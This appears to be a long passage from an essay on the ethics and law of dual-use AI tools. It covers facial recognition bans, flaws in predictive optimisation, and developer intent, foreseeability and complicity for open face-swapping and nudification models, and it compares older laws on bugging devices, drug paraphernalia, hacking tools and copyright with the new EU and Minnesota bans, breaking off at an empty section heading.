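Facial recognition identifies people without relying on any theory about character. In *The Case for Banning Law Enforcement from Using Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), the philosopher Evan Selinger and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog discuss errors and racial bias, but they object to the technology mainly because it works. They argue that problems would remain at 100% accuracy, and that an accurate system might be more dangerous because those in power would want to use it more often.

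Selinger and Hartzog focus on how easily police can collect and search images of faces. Cameras can photograph a crowd from a distance, without anyone's cooperation, whereas police usually need physical contact to take fingerprints. By their account, the FBI could search about 640 million photographs but held only 145 million fingerprint records. People who expect police to identify them may stay away from protests or places of worship. Selinger and Hartzog also quote Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested after a false match and held for almost 30 hours. Williams said he wouldn't want his daughters' faces in a government database even if the technology became accurate.

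Face recognition has legitimate uses, and it passes the success test because identifying a missing child wrongs nobody. In *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, Hartzog argues from the containment test that even benign uses get people used to the technology and make mass surveillance nearly inevitable. He thinks only a ban can prevent that surveillance.

Consent doesn't help with facial surveillance as it does with nudification. In *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, Selinger and Hartzog (2019) argue that people can't understand the risks well enough to agree to them, and that facial surveillance also threatens shared interests. Agreeing to a nude image mainly affects the person who agrees, but if most people agree to face scanning, it becomes harder for everyone else to go unrecognised.

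Other critics of facial recognition propose different limits. Stark (2019), in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, writes that the technology has "few legitimate uses" and needs controls as strict as those on nuclear waste. Plutonium still powers some instruments on space probes, so the comparison supports strict control better than a total ban. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, judges the technology partly by who uses it. It wants to ban government use, which it considers too threatening.

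Defenders of the cameras point to the 173 arrests in Croydon. The Home Office also cites a police report that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. Crime may have fallen in places without cameras too, so these figures don't show that the cameras were responsible. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching orders or registration rules. Supporters will see these stops as a useful check on dangerous people, but critics will point out that police didn't arrest the other 79 for a breach.

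SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the Croydon cameras, a figure the Home Office left out. That is about 2,700 people for each arrest. Whether the arrests justify this depends on how much a scan harms someone the police aren't looking for. *The ethical application of biometric facial recognition technology* weighs security against privacy, autonomy and democratic accountability, an approach that allows some uses and rules out others.

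The dispute is largely about whether rules can keep the use of facial recognition within limits. The British government plans to let police use live face recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. If this works, the harm can be contained and the case for a total ban becomes much weaker. Hartzog would expect each successful trial to lead to another, and London's police did announce cameras for the West End and Soho after the Croydon pilot. This single expansion is consistent with his prediction, but one would also expect a useful technology to spread under sensible rules.

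### Predicting people's futures

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to a different category, predictive optimisation, which they define as using machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then using the prediction to make a decision about that person. Examples include software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial or helps lenders decide who gets a loan. The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 examples, and examined eight of the most consequential in detail.

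They identify seven flaws that engineers can't easily fix:

- A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. A judge might set high bail because someone seems likely to reoffend, but high bail can itself make reoffending more likely.
- Developers often measure the wrong thing. One healthcare tool predicted patients' costs as a substitute for their needs, although people with poor access to care cost less.
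- The training data may not match the place where people use the tool. Some US courts used a risk tool in areas where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, and detained too many people as a result.
- Some outcomes are hard to predict at all. The company behind a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, claimed a score of at least 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A later study measured 0.63.
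- A tool can treat groups equally by a statistical measure and still deepen existing inequality.
- People need a way to challenge decisions, and providing one uses up much of the money that automation was meant to save. A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, and many had no recourse.
- People change their behaviour in response to the tool. A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, because failing younger would have improved their chances of a transplant.

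Most of these are reasons to think such systems don't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. The bail example is different because the decision can be harmful even when the prediction is right. But Wang and colleagues don't argue that predicting someone's future is always wrong. Their emphasis has also changed. In 2022 they wrote that the flaws made predictive optimisation "presumptively illegitimate", and in the 2024 journal version that the flaws cause it to "fail on its own terms".

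Developers reply that their systems work. Upstart, a lending company, says its model is significantly more accurate than traditional ones. Defenders can also point out that the alternative is usually a human official, who may be biased, inconsistent and just as bad at predicting the future. A flaw in the software counts against using it only if the software does worse than whatever would replace it. Wang and colleagues chose their eight examples for their impact, so the flaws might be less common among the other 39.

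These replies are easier to accommodate than those to Stark and Hutson or to Selinger and Hartzog, because Wang and colleagues don't propose a ban. They would presume each system illegitimate unless its developer explains how it avoids the seven flaws. All four later co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), on how to connect predictions with good decisions. They would have had little reason to work on that if they considered the whole category beyond repair.

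This kind of presumption suits a county or company that buys a system for one purpose, because someone can examine the data, the decision and the appeals process together. It is harder to apply to an open tool. A developer who publishes a prediction model can describe how they trained it, but can't say which population it will be used on, what decision it will inform or whether anyone will hear an appeal.

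## Why developer intent may not matter, and when it does

Developers who publish an open tool can't control how people use it, but they can say how they would like people to use it. Many do so in a licence or an ethics statement. One argument holds that this should make little difference to how anyone treats the tool:

1. A victim's injury is the same whatever the developer intended.
2. Intentions are easy to disclaim and hard to prove.
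3. Developers can foresee some harmful uses before they release a tool.
4. They can often reduce those uses at an acceptable cost.
5. So people should judge a tool by its design and foreseeable use, not by its developer's intentions.

The argument that developer intent doesn't matter is strong when a host or lawmaker is deciding whether a tool should be available. It is a weaker guide to blame, which depends partly on what the developer knew and wanted.

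### One program, three releases

Suppose three developers publish identical face-swapping code. Anna states on her page that she opposes swapping anyone's face without consent. Ben provides only installation instructions. Carl advertises the code as a way to create nude images of any woman from her photographs.

The project that Widder and colleagues studied had an ethics statement, while a rival project's page linked to a pornographic website. The first project's leaders felt it was unfair that Google and GitHub had restricted their project but apparently not the rival.

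If someone puts a classmate's face into a pornographic video, the classmate suffers the same injury whichever of the three copies was used. Widder and colleagues cite research on victims of such videos, who experienced anxiety, illness and job loss. Total harm may still differ, because Carl's advertisement will probably attract more people who want to make these videos.

Anna wrote her statement in a few minutes, and developers often make similar ones. Kamachee and colleagues examined ten video model families, five of which have licences that forbid non-consensual intimate imagery. For four of those five, they found no report of any technical measure against it, such as filtering the training data or testing what the model could produce. One of the four was Stable Video Diffusion. Its licence has two sections on the subject, but it was the model that came up most often in the sexual Reddit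 communities. The developers may have done more than they reported, but the licence terms alone are little evidence that they did.

Developers rarely enforce these terms. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), no model developer was known to have gone to court over responsible-use terms, even after clear evidence of misuse. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) gives the example of Meta, whose open-weight models were allegedly used for military purposes that the licence prohibited.

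If Anna secretly hoped that people would make pornography with her program, and had written her statement only so that GitHub would leave the program alone, her page would look the same. Carl's purpose is easy to prove only because he advertised it. If hosts judged tools by stated intentions alone, Carl could protect himself by copying Anna's statement.

*Operational Agency* (2026) suggests using better evidence of a developer's care, such as whether the safeguards are robust. This evidence would help compare Anna's program with a safer one, but it can't distinguish Anna from Carl, because their code is identical.

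### Foreseeable harm and the duty of care

A harm is foreseeable if a reasonably careful person in the developer's position would expect it, even if the developer did not. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable precautions against such harm. Both ideas have legal versions, but they also describe what people owe one another where no law applies.

Under "The Rules", a set of principles for computing professionals, people who design, develop or deploy a computing artefact are responsible for its foreseeable effects, and one person's share of the responsibility doesn't shrink because more people become involved (quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017).

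By this standard, all three developers should expect some users to make pornography of people without their consent, because people have used face-swapping software for this since 2017. Ben might say he never thought about it, although he should have. Anna can't say that, because she mentions the abuse in her statement.

Kamachee and colleagues make a similar case about video models. They conclude that developers "foreseeably contribute to mitigatable downstream harm" if they train a realistic model without effectively filtering out sexual content, omit adequate safeguards after training, and publish the weights. This conclusion applies whatever the developers intended. The researchers also say that open weights are not necessarily harmful on balance.

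Kamachee and colleagues present good evidence that the harm is foreseeable. People had been abusing open image models since 2022, so anyone releasing a similar video model in 2025 had a clear precedent. The evidence that developers could have reduced the harm is less direct. Kamachee and colleagues point to Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI trained on filtered images and which people making sexual content largely avoided. But they acknowledge that video developers report too little for anyone to trace particular harms to particular omissions.

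Rachel Adams, who heads the Global Center on AI Governance, takes a similar position in a Reuters report carried by Carrier Management. Adams says laboratories "are not responsible for every downstream misuse", because much of it is hard to anticipate, but they still have a duty of care to anticipate foreseeable harms, document risks, and provide guidance and tools for reducing them. Microsoft told Reuters that it evaluates its open models for misuse before release. Meta declined to answer questions about developers' responsibilities and pointed to its safety tools and responsible use guide.

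If Adams is right, a statement like Anna's is at most a start on this duty, because she has documented a risk but done nothing to reduce it. But Adams was talking about laboratories, and a volunteer can't reasonably be expected to do as much as Meta.

How much a developer should do to prevent harm depends partly on cost. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the owner still breached the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. Similarly, a video developer can't excuse a missing safeguard by pointing out that most other developers don't report one either.

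*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives a well-known formula for this comparison, P × L > B, and notes that scholars dispute it. On the usual reading, conduct is negligent if the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L) exceeds the burden of preventing it (B). For an open tool, the left side should include only the harm that a precaution would prevent, since some users will remove it. Suppose 1,000 people would abuse Anna's program, and a simple filter would stop 100 who don't know how to remove it. The filter's failure to stop the other 900 is no reason to leave it out. Comparing a victim's humiliation with a programmer's working hours is harder, and the formula provides no way to do it.

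*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that precautions before release are especially important for open-weight models because a developer can't undo the release. The title suggests that developers could start by asking who is likely to misuse a model.

Some scientists would reject this duty altogether. In *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, Douglas (2014) uses "scientific isolationism" for the view that scientists may decide what knowledge to produce without morally assessing its likely uses. This view is easier to accept if someone else will assess those uses before anyone is hurt, but with an open tool there may be nobody between the developer and the abuser to do so.

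### Whether the release is wrong

Until around 1970, most moral philosophers thought that an agent's intention could affect whether an act was permissible, as McMahan (2009) explains in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*. The traditional statement of this idea, the doctrine of double effect, holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a goal or a means.

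In the standard example, one bomber attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die, while another kills the same number of civilians to break the enemy's will. Many people think only the first attack is permissible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* lists four traditional conditions for an act with both good and bad effects to be permissible. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must not intend the bad effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good must be great enough to justify the bad. Plausible versions also require the agent to minimise the harm and look for less harmful alternatives.

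Carl fails the doctrine's test because he wants people to make the images. Anna, if she is sincere, intends only satire and film effects, but she still has to show that these benefits justify the abuse she foresees and that she has tried to reduce it. In the encyclopedia's example, a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine can't justify it by saying they foresaw the death but didn't intend it. So even a doctrine that gives intention a central place doesn't excuse Anna if she left out an easy safeguard.

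The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks the doctrine is mistaken. In Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, he imagines a military commander asking a prime minister whether a raid on a munitions factory would be permissible, given that it will kill civilians. Scanlon thinks the answer depends on whether destroying the factory justifies the deaths, not on what the commander intends. He also discusses a case from Judith Thomson in which a dying patient wants a painkiller that will end his life, and his doctor dislikes him and looks forward to his death. The doctor has a bad motive, but the patient shouldn't have to wait for a doctor with a better one.

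Scanlon thinks the doctrine appeals to people because they confuse what makes an act wrong with what is wrong with the agent's reasoning. On this view, whether the release is permissible doesn't depend on whether Anna is sincere or secretly hopes for pornography, because the code, the page and the people who download the program are the same in both cases.

Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, describes two exceptions that Scanlon accepts in a later book, *Moral Dimensions* (2008). Intentions can help predict what someone will do next, and it can be wrong to mislead people about intentions they rely on. If Anna is insincere, she may later help users make pornography, and she wrongs any volunteers who contributed code because they believed her statement.

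Lillehammer doubts these exceptions are enough. Suppose someone tells your friends a true but embarrassing story about you, purely to humiliate you. Lillehammer thinks the intention is part of what makes this an act of humiliation, and that this explains why it is wrong. The example fits a user who makes a nude image to humiliate a classmate, and perhaps Carl's advertisement. It fits Anna's release less well, because publishing general face-swapping code does not in itself humiliate anyone.

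The philosophers therefore disagree mainly about whether a bad intention can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. Neither side thinks Anna's good intention alone makes her release permissible.

### Whether the developer is to blame

Philosophers discuss blame for helping a wrongdoer as a question of complicity. In *On complicity and compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2017) define complicity as a causal or potentially causal secondary contribution to a wrong that someone else commits. Its degree depends partly on how close the contribution is to the wrong and whether the contributor can reverse it. Publishing code is several steps away from making a pornographic video, which counts in a developer's favour, but the developer can't take the code back.

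A summary of their theory, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives a formula for blame:

Blame = (R × B × C) + (R × S)

R is the person's responsibility, which depends on how freely they acted and what they knew. B is how bad the wrong is, C is how much they contributed, and S is how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows how they combine. A bank teller who opens a vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but isn't to blame, because R is zero. Someone who shares none of the wrongdoer's purpose can still be to blame, because the first half of the formula doesn't include S.

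If abusers use the three programs equally, Carl is more to blame than a sincere Anna because he shares their purpose. How Ben compares depends on what he knew and wanted, which we can't tell from his silence. Anna's statement is some evidence that she doesn't share the abusers' purpose, but it is also evidence that she knew about them, so it is harder for her to claim ignorance. The statement reduces her contribution to the abuse only if it changes what people do, for instance because she refuses to help anyone who ignores it.

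Contributing to a wrong can be the best choice available. Lepora and Goodin discuss aid workers who can feed starving people only by supplying a warlord. They think it is better to admit that this contributes to wrongdoing than to deny it "on the grounds that your own intentions are pure". Similarly, Anna could argue that her program does enough good for artists to justify releasing it, while admitting that it helps abusers.

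*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes a rival account based on intention. Users are responsible for what they ask a system to do, and developers for the abilities and tendencies they build into it. The paper compares a developer to the maker of a fair die, who chooses the odds but not the result of any throw. The developer's degree of fault for a particular harm then depends on how foreseeable it was. So even this account relies on foreseeability when the developer didn't want the harm.

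### Whether the tool should be available

A host deciding whether to carry the three programs has little reason to consider what their developers privately want. It should ask what the program does, who is likely to use it and whether a safer version is possible. The answers are the same for the code of all three programs. If the host removes Carl's copy but keeps Anna's, Carl's customers can download Anna's instead.

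The host still has a good reason to remove Carl's page, because the advertisement attracts abusers and shows people a use for the program that they hadn't thought of.

| | Anna: ethics statement | Ben: no statement | Carl: advertised for undressing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injury to each victim | Same | Same | Same |
| Likely users | Mixed, with fewer abusers if she turns them away | Mixed | Mostly people who want sexual images |
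| Is the release wrong? | Yes, if the abuse outweighs the benefits or she left out an affordable safeguard | Same as for Anna | Yes |
| Blame | Less than Carl if sincere, but she knew of the risk | Depends on what he knew and wanted | Most |
| Response | Ask for safeguards, and remove the code if the remaining harm is too great | Same, and ask for a warning about misuse | Remove the page and act against Carl |

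### A user's later choice

A developer might object that they aren't responsible when an adult freely chooses to abuse their tool. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016) quotes a classic version of this argument from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They wrote that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility, if the two weren't acting together and the second intended the harm or recklessly risked it.

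Bazargan-Forward discusses a construction worker who carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight. A vandal takes it for a joyride and damages some property. If the vandal escapes, the property's owners can fairly ask the worker for compensation, even though the vandal chose to do this. In another case, someone lends a friend a car for an illegal race, and the friend hits a pedestrian. The lender knew what the friend was planning, while the worker only should have known that someone might take the bulldozer. Anna is in between, because she knows that some people will abuse her program but not who they are.

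Bazargan-Forward adds that the vandal wrongs the worker as well as the owners, by using the worker's mistake for an end the worker rejects. The developer's intention therefore affects who is wronged. If Anna is sincere, someone who makes pornography with her program also wrongs her, but someone who does so with Carl's program is doing what Carl wanted.

This reply applies only to careless developers. If Anna had taken every reasonable precaution, she would be more like a worker who locked the bulldozer and took the keys home. The objection is also about adults, but many of the people who make these images are teenagers.

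### Foreseeability in hindsight

Misuse can look obvious in hindsight. People can also use a general AI model for almost any crime, so a developer could vaguely foresee almost any misuse. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) points out that new uses can appear after release even when developers have checked carefully beforehand.

The best reply is to ask more specifically whether, at the time of release, the developer could have named the harm, the people likely to cause it and a precaution against it. Anna could have named all three. But if South Korean court officials published their judgments before such models existed, they could hardly have foreseen that Kim and colleagues would use some of them to train a model that gives criminal advice.

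General language models are harder to judge. Their developers know that criminals will use them to write scam emails, so the harm is foreseeable. But a model that refused to write any email that might be a scam would be much less useful. There may be no reasonable precaution, in which case the fourth premise fails. A developer who can foresee a harm but do little to prevent it still has to consider whether the release is worth the harm, though releasing the model isn't careless in itself.

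### The burden on volunteers

Strict rules might deter volunteers and researchers more than criminals, who won't comply anyway. A student who publishes a model can't afford a team of safety testers. Kamachee and colleagues partly agree, warning that some measures, such as releasing a model in stages, may burden small developers and academics more than large companies.

Some proposals would therefore limit developers' legal liability. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends that regulators focus on how people deploy models, and that they offer legal protection to developers who follow good practice. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further, proposing to protect participating companies from negligence claims and similar lawsuits when users misuse their models. The companies would still have to obey consumer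 protection, civil rights and other statutes.

The objection is more persuasive against heavy penalties than against a moral duty, which can depend on what a person is able to do. Such a duty might require a company to test its model thoroughly, but require Anna only to warn users, add a simple filter and refuse to help abusers. The rules can also be useful without changing criminals' minds, because many abusers depend on tools that other people build and may be affected by what those people decide to release.

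Even modest expectations will discourage some volunteers, particularly if they aren't sure what others expect of them. This drawback is greater for a tool with many good uses than for one like Carl's.

### How a stated purpose changes a tool's users

The last objection is that a developer's stated purpose matters because it affects who uses a tool. Widder and colleagues found some evidence for this. One participant told them that most people in the face-swapping community were rather hostile to newcomers who asked for tips on making pornography. Those newcomers would probably have preferred the rival project that linked to a pornographic website, so some abusers may have switched programs rather than stopped.

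This is a good reason to take stated purposes into account, and doing so is compatible with the argument. Anna's statement and Carl's advertisement are actions with foreseeable effects on who uses the code. A host can consider those effects without deciding whether either developer was sincere.

Anna's sincerity starts to matter when a user asks her for help with a pornographic video. If she is sincere, she will refuse and perhaps ban the user; otherwise, she may answer in private. Hosts can't know her intentions directly, but her public responses to such requests are better evidence of them than the statement on her page.

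## How older laws judge a tool by purpose, design and knowledge

Lawmakers and judges had to deal with hidden intentions long before AI. People who sold disguised microphones, drug pipes, hacking programs and video recorders could all say that they didn't want anyone to break the law. The laws on these products use five tests, listed here from the one that depends most on the maker's mind to the one that depends least:

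1. Purpose: whether the maker or seller wanted people to use the tool for a wrong.
2. Inducement: whether they encouraged that use through words or actions.
3. Knowledge: whether they knew, or should have known, about it.
4. Objective design: whether the tool is mainly suited to that use.
5. Other uses: whether the tool has no other substantial use.

Most of these laws combine two or more tests.

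### Tools that legislatures ban

Section 2512 of the U.S. Code, which dates from 1968, makes it a crime to manufacture, possess, sell or mail a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The person must know this about the device or have reason to know it, but prosecutors don't have to prove that a seller wanted anyone to eavesdrop.

According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 1060*, Congress had in mind microphones disguised as martini olives, cuff links and staplers. Congress exempted the directional microphones that broadcasters use at sports events, although someone could presumably point one at a private conversation. A separate clause bans advertising any device for secret interception, even one mainly useful for something else. A shop may therefore sell an ordinary microphone but not advertise it as a bug. This resembles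 the distinction between publishing general face-swapping code and advertising the same code for undressing women.

American law on drug paraphernalia covers items "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs. In *Posters 'N' Things, Ltd. v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court read "primarily intended" objectively, as a reference to how people are likely to use the item, and rejected the defendants' argument that it referred to their own intent. Although the statute doesn't expressly require knowledge, the Court held that prosecutors must show the seller knew customers in general were likely to use the items with drugs, but not that any particular customer would.

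An objective test can still take account of an item's surroundings. In *United States v. Search of Music City*, a court counted a company's scales as drug paraphernalia. Scales have many uses, but the company kept these in a warehouse with other drug paraphernalia. The same scales in a kitchen shop would presumably have been lawful.

The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, opened for signature in 2001, combines a test of design with a test of purpose. Article 6 requires countries to criminalise making or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into a computer. The maker or distributor must also act without right and intend that someone use the program for such an offence.

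The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), which is not an authoritative interpretation, describes the Convention's rule on programs used for crime as a compromise. The drafters thought that a ban on programs designed only for crime would be too narrow, because prosecutors would struggle to prove that a program had no other purpose. They also rejected a rule that would cover every program and rely on intent alone.

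Article 6 protects people who make or share such programs for other purposes, including authorised testing of a computer system. A security tester and a criminal hacker may use the same program, so it's impossible to tell them apart by its design. The difference is that the tester has the owner's permission and isn't trying to commit a crime.

### Products with lawful and unlawful uses

Copyright law is more favourable to people who make tools. The US Copyright Act doesn't say when one person is liable for another's infringement, so judges have developed the rules, partly by borrowing from patent law.

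In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), two film companies sued Sony for selling the Betamax video recorder, which some customers used to copy programmes unlawfully. Most customers mainly recorded programmes to watch once later, which the Court considered lawful. Some copyright owners also welcomed or didn't object to home recording. By five votes to four, the Court held that selling a copying device isn't contributory infringement if the device is merely "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Sony could expect some customers to break the law, but its only contact with them was at the sale.

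Two decades later, Grokster and StreamCast relied on this rule to defend their free file-sharing software. A study for the film and music companies that sued them found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted, a figure the defendants disputed. The lower courts ruled for the defendants because the software also had lawful uses. The Supreme Court unanimously set that ruling aside in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). It held that someone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that results. Clear statements or other active steps can prove that purpose.

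There was plenty of such evidence. Both companies had courted users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that was losing in court. They helped users who asked how to play copyrighted films they had downloaded. They also earned more from advertising as more people used the software, and neither tried to filter out copyrighted files. The Court said that failing to filter would not be enough by itself, and neither would knowing about infringement or providing ordinary technical support and updates.

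The Court had already applied this idea in 1911, when it held a film company liable for unauthorised showings of its film of *Ben-Hur* because the company "not only expected but invoked by advertisement" that use.

The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed liability further in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices of alleged infringement by its subscribers in two years. Cox disconnected only 32 subscribers for repeated infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

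On 25 March 2026, all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. The copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or "tailored" the service to it, meaning that the service has no other substantial use. Knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to hold AI companies liable when their users infringe copyright.

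Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but, unlike the majority, would have kept liability for aiding and abetting, and would sometimes infer intent from what a provider knew. They found that Cox knew too little to be liable, because it could not tell who in a household had used the connection.

For more than 50 years, appeals courts had held people liable for copyright infringement if they knew about it and materially contributed to it. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the Supreme Court's own rule for trademarks is still close to this. A supplier is liable if it keeps supplying someone it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing a trademark. The same knowledge can therefore make a company liable for a customer's trademark infringement but not for a customer's copyright infringement. Ochoa expects defendants in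 trademark cases to use the Cox decision to challenge the trademark rule.

### The five tests applied to two models

Suppose one developer releases an open-weight model trained to turn photographs of clothed people into nudes, and provides instructions but doesn't advertise it. Another releases a general image model under a licence that forbids sexual images of real people without their consent. The laws above weren't written for such images, but one can apply their tests by treating making a nude image of someone without their consent as the wrongful act.

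| Test | Older example | Nudification model | General image model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Intent requirement in the Budapest Convention | Fails if someone can prove the developer wanted images made without consent | Same, but such a purpose is less likely |
| Inducement | Grokster | Passes unless the developer encourages abuse | Passes unless the developer encourages abuse |
| Knowledge | Posters 'N' Things | Almost certainly fails, since the likely use is obvious | Probably passes, if knowing about some abusers isn't enough |
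| Objective design | Wiretap-device statute | Probably fails | Passes |
| Other uses | Sony | Probably fails, but the developer has an argument | Passes |

The first two tests are the easiest for the nudification developer to pass. They could say the model is for consenting adults and avoid encouraging abuse. But keeping such encouragement off the model's page might not be enough, because a court could also look at private messages, as the Supreme Court did with StreamCast's internal emails.

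Under the knowledge test, both developers will usually pass if they must know that a particular person will abuse the model, because they never learn who downloads it, but both fail if it is enough to know that some people will. The rule in Posters 'N' Things falls between these and separates the two models better, because it concerns what customers in general are likely to do.

Developers can sometimes meet a knowledge test even if they avoid learning the facts. Ochoa explains that in patent law, "willful blindness", which is believing that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation, can count as knowledge. The face-swapping project leader who tried not to read the details in his crash logs came close to this, but whether he met the standard would depend on what he believed about the consent of the people in the videos. Under the inducement test, his bug fixes would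 probably count as ordinary technical support.

The nudification model's design shows that it is for undressing people, but not that it is for undressing them without consent, because it works the same way whether or not the person in the photograph has agreed. Objective design is therefore a less certain ground for condemning the model than for condemning a microphone inside a martini olive, where the olive's main purpose is to keep people from noticing the microphone. To establish that the model is for undressing people without consent, a court would need evidence of how people are likely to use it, much as the warehouse helped explain the scales. The public Grok replies offer some indirect evidence, since few of the users who got sexualised images appeared to be asking for pictures of themselves, though people may use a private tool differently.

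The developer's best argument under the last test is that the model could have more consensual uses in future. In Grokster, the justices disagreed about how much lawful use is "substantial". Justice Breyer, joined by two others, thought about 10% was enough, partly because a similar share of Betamax recordings was authorised and partly because lawful file-sharing seemed likely to grow. He accepted that 10% might be too little if it were never going to grow. Justice Ginsburg, also joined by two others, found the evidence of lawful use mostly anecdotal, and warned that even a large number of lawful copies could be a tiny share of the total. The Court left the question open. A nudification developer would need a court to take Breyer's approach, and would need some evidence that consensual use was likely to grow.

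The last test depends least on what the maker was thinking, but the Court justified it as a way to infer intent. The Court reasoned in Grokster that if a product is "good for nothing else", one can fairly presume the seller meant people to use it unlawfully. A product with substantial lawful uses doesn't support that presumption, so a plaintiff needs other evidence of intent.

For these two models, the tests of knowledge and design work better than the tests of purpose and inducement. The knowledge and design tests probably cover the nudification model even if its developer says nothing incriminating, and they do not cover the general model. The purpose and inducement tests are still useful against someone who promotes a general model for abuse, because the other tests would not cover that model.

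### Models that change after release

These comparisons work best for a finished device, such as a disguised microphone, which usually has one maker and a fairly fixed function. They fit an open model less well because people the original developer never meets can alter it after release.

The Budapest Convention covers programs "adapted" for crime as well as those designed for it, and the wiretap statute covers people who assemble a device as well as those who manufacture it. Similar wording would cover someone who turns a general model into a nudification model. It would be much harder to apply to the developer of the original model, which is more like an ordinary microphone than a bugging device.

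Patent law makes a similar distinction between ordinary goods and parts made especially for an infringing product. A general image model resembles the ordinary goods, while an adapter is more like a special part. But an adapter isn't necessarily made for abuse, since even one trained on a classmate's face has harmless uses.

It is also unclear which version of the model a court should judge. Breyer noted that the video recorder led to an industry renting films for home viewing, which the Court never mentioned in Sony. People can likewise find new uses for an open model, but they can also change what it does. A court that judges only the original weights will ignore those changes, while one that includes every later adapter will judge the developer partly on other people's work.

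A rule based on knowledge of particular users creates a different problem, because it would require more of an operator who can see abuse than of a developer who gave up the ability to see it. Ochoa criticises the majority in the Cox case for overlooking the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold its recorders and had no further involvement with the buyers, while Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and could disconnect them. The developer of an open-weight model is more like Sony, and the operator of a hosted model is more like Cox. A rule based on knowledge might therefore encourage companies to release weights to avoid responsibility. Grokster and StreamCast had likewise avoided the central index that helped make Napster liable, so they couldn't see which files their users copied. The Supreme Court dealt with this by looking at what the companies had said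 and done.

Copyright law's tolerance for dual-use products also rests on how the justices in the Sony case balanced the interests of copyright owners against those of people who wanted to make and use new technology. They found no likelihood that recording programmes to watch later would cause more than minimal harm to the value of the copyrights. A nude image of a classmate can do much more serious harm, so a share of lawful use that would protect a video recorder may be too small to excuse a nudification model.

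## New bans on AI tools and the tests they use

In 2026 the European Union and the US state of Minnesota both passed laws banning nudification tools themselves. Whether the EU ban covers a tool depends on what the tool is for and what precautions its provider took. Minnesota's ban depends on whether a user without special skill can make a nude image with the tool. A federal appeals court has put the Minnesota law on hold.

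### Faulty systems and banned practices in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats faulty systems and harmful uses differently. A company may sell a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, if it keeps the system's faults under control. The European Union names bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, weak defences against attack and a lack of transparency as the main risks. Article 5 bans certain practices outright, such as building a face-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping faces from the internet, however accurate the database is.

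This division is close to the repair test, but the Act sorts uses rather than technologies, so it bans some uses of face recognition and allows others. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a few listed purposes, such as finding a missing person. Searching recorded footage for a face is a high-risk use, which the Act allows under conditions.

Most of Article 5 has applied since February 2025. The main requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. Lawmakers postponed them partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

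The Act exempts many AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but the exemption doesn't cover banned practices. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls the exemption surprisingly limited, and OpenUK's *State of Open* (2024) notes that the Act still applies to a prohibited system released under an open licence. Article 5 therefore covers a nudification tool even if its developer gives it away with its source code.

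### What the EU banned

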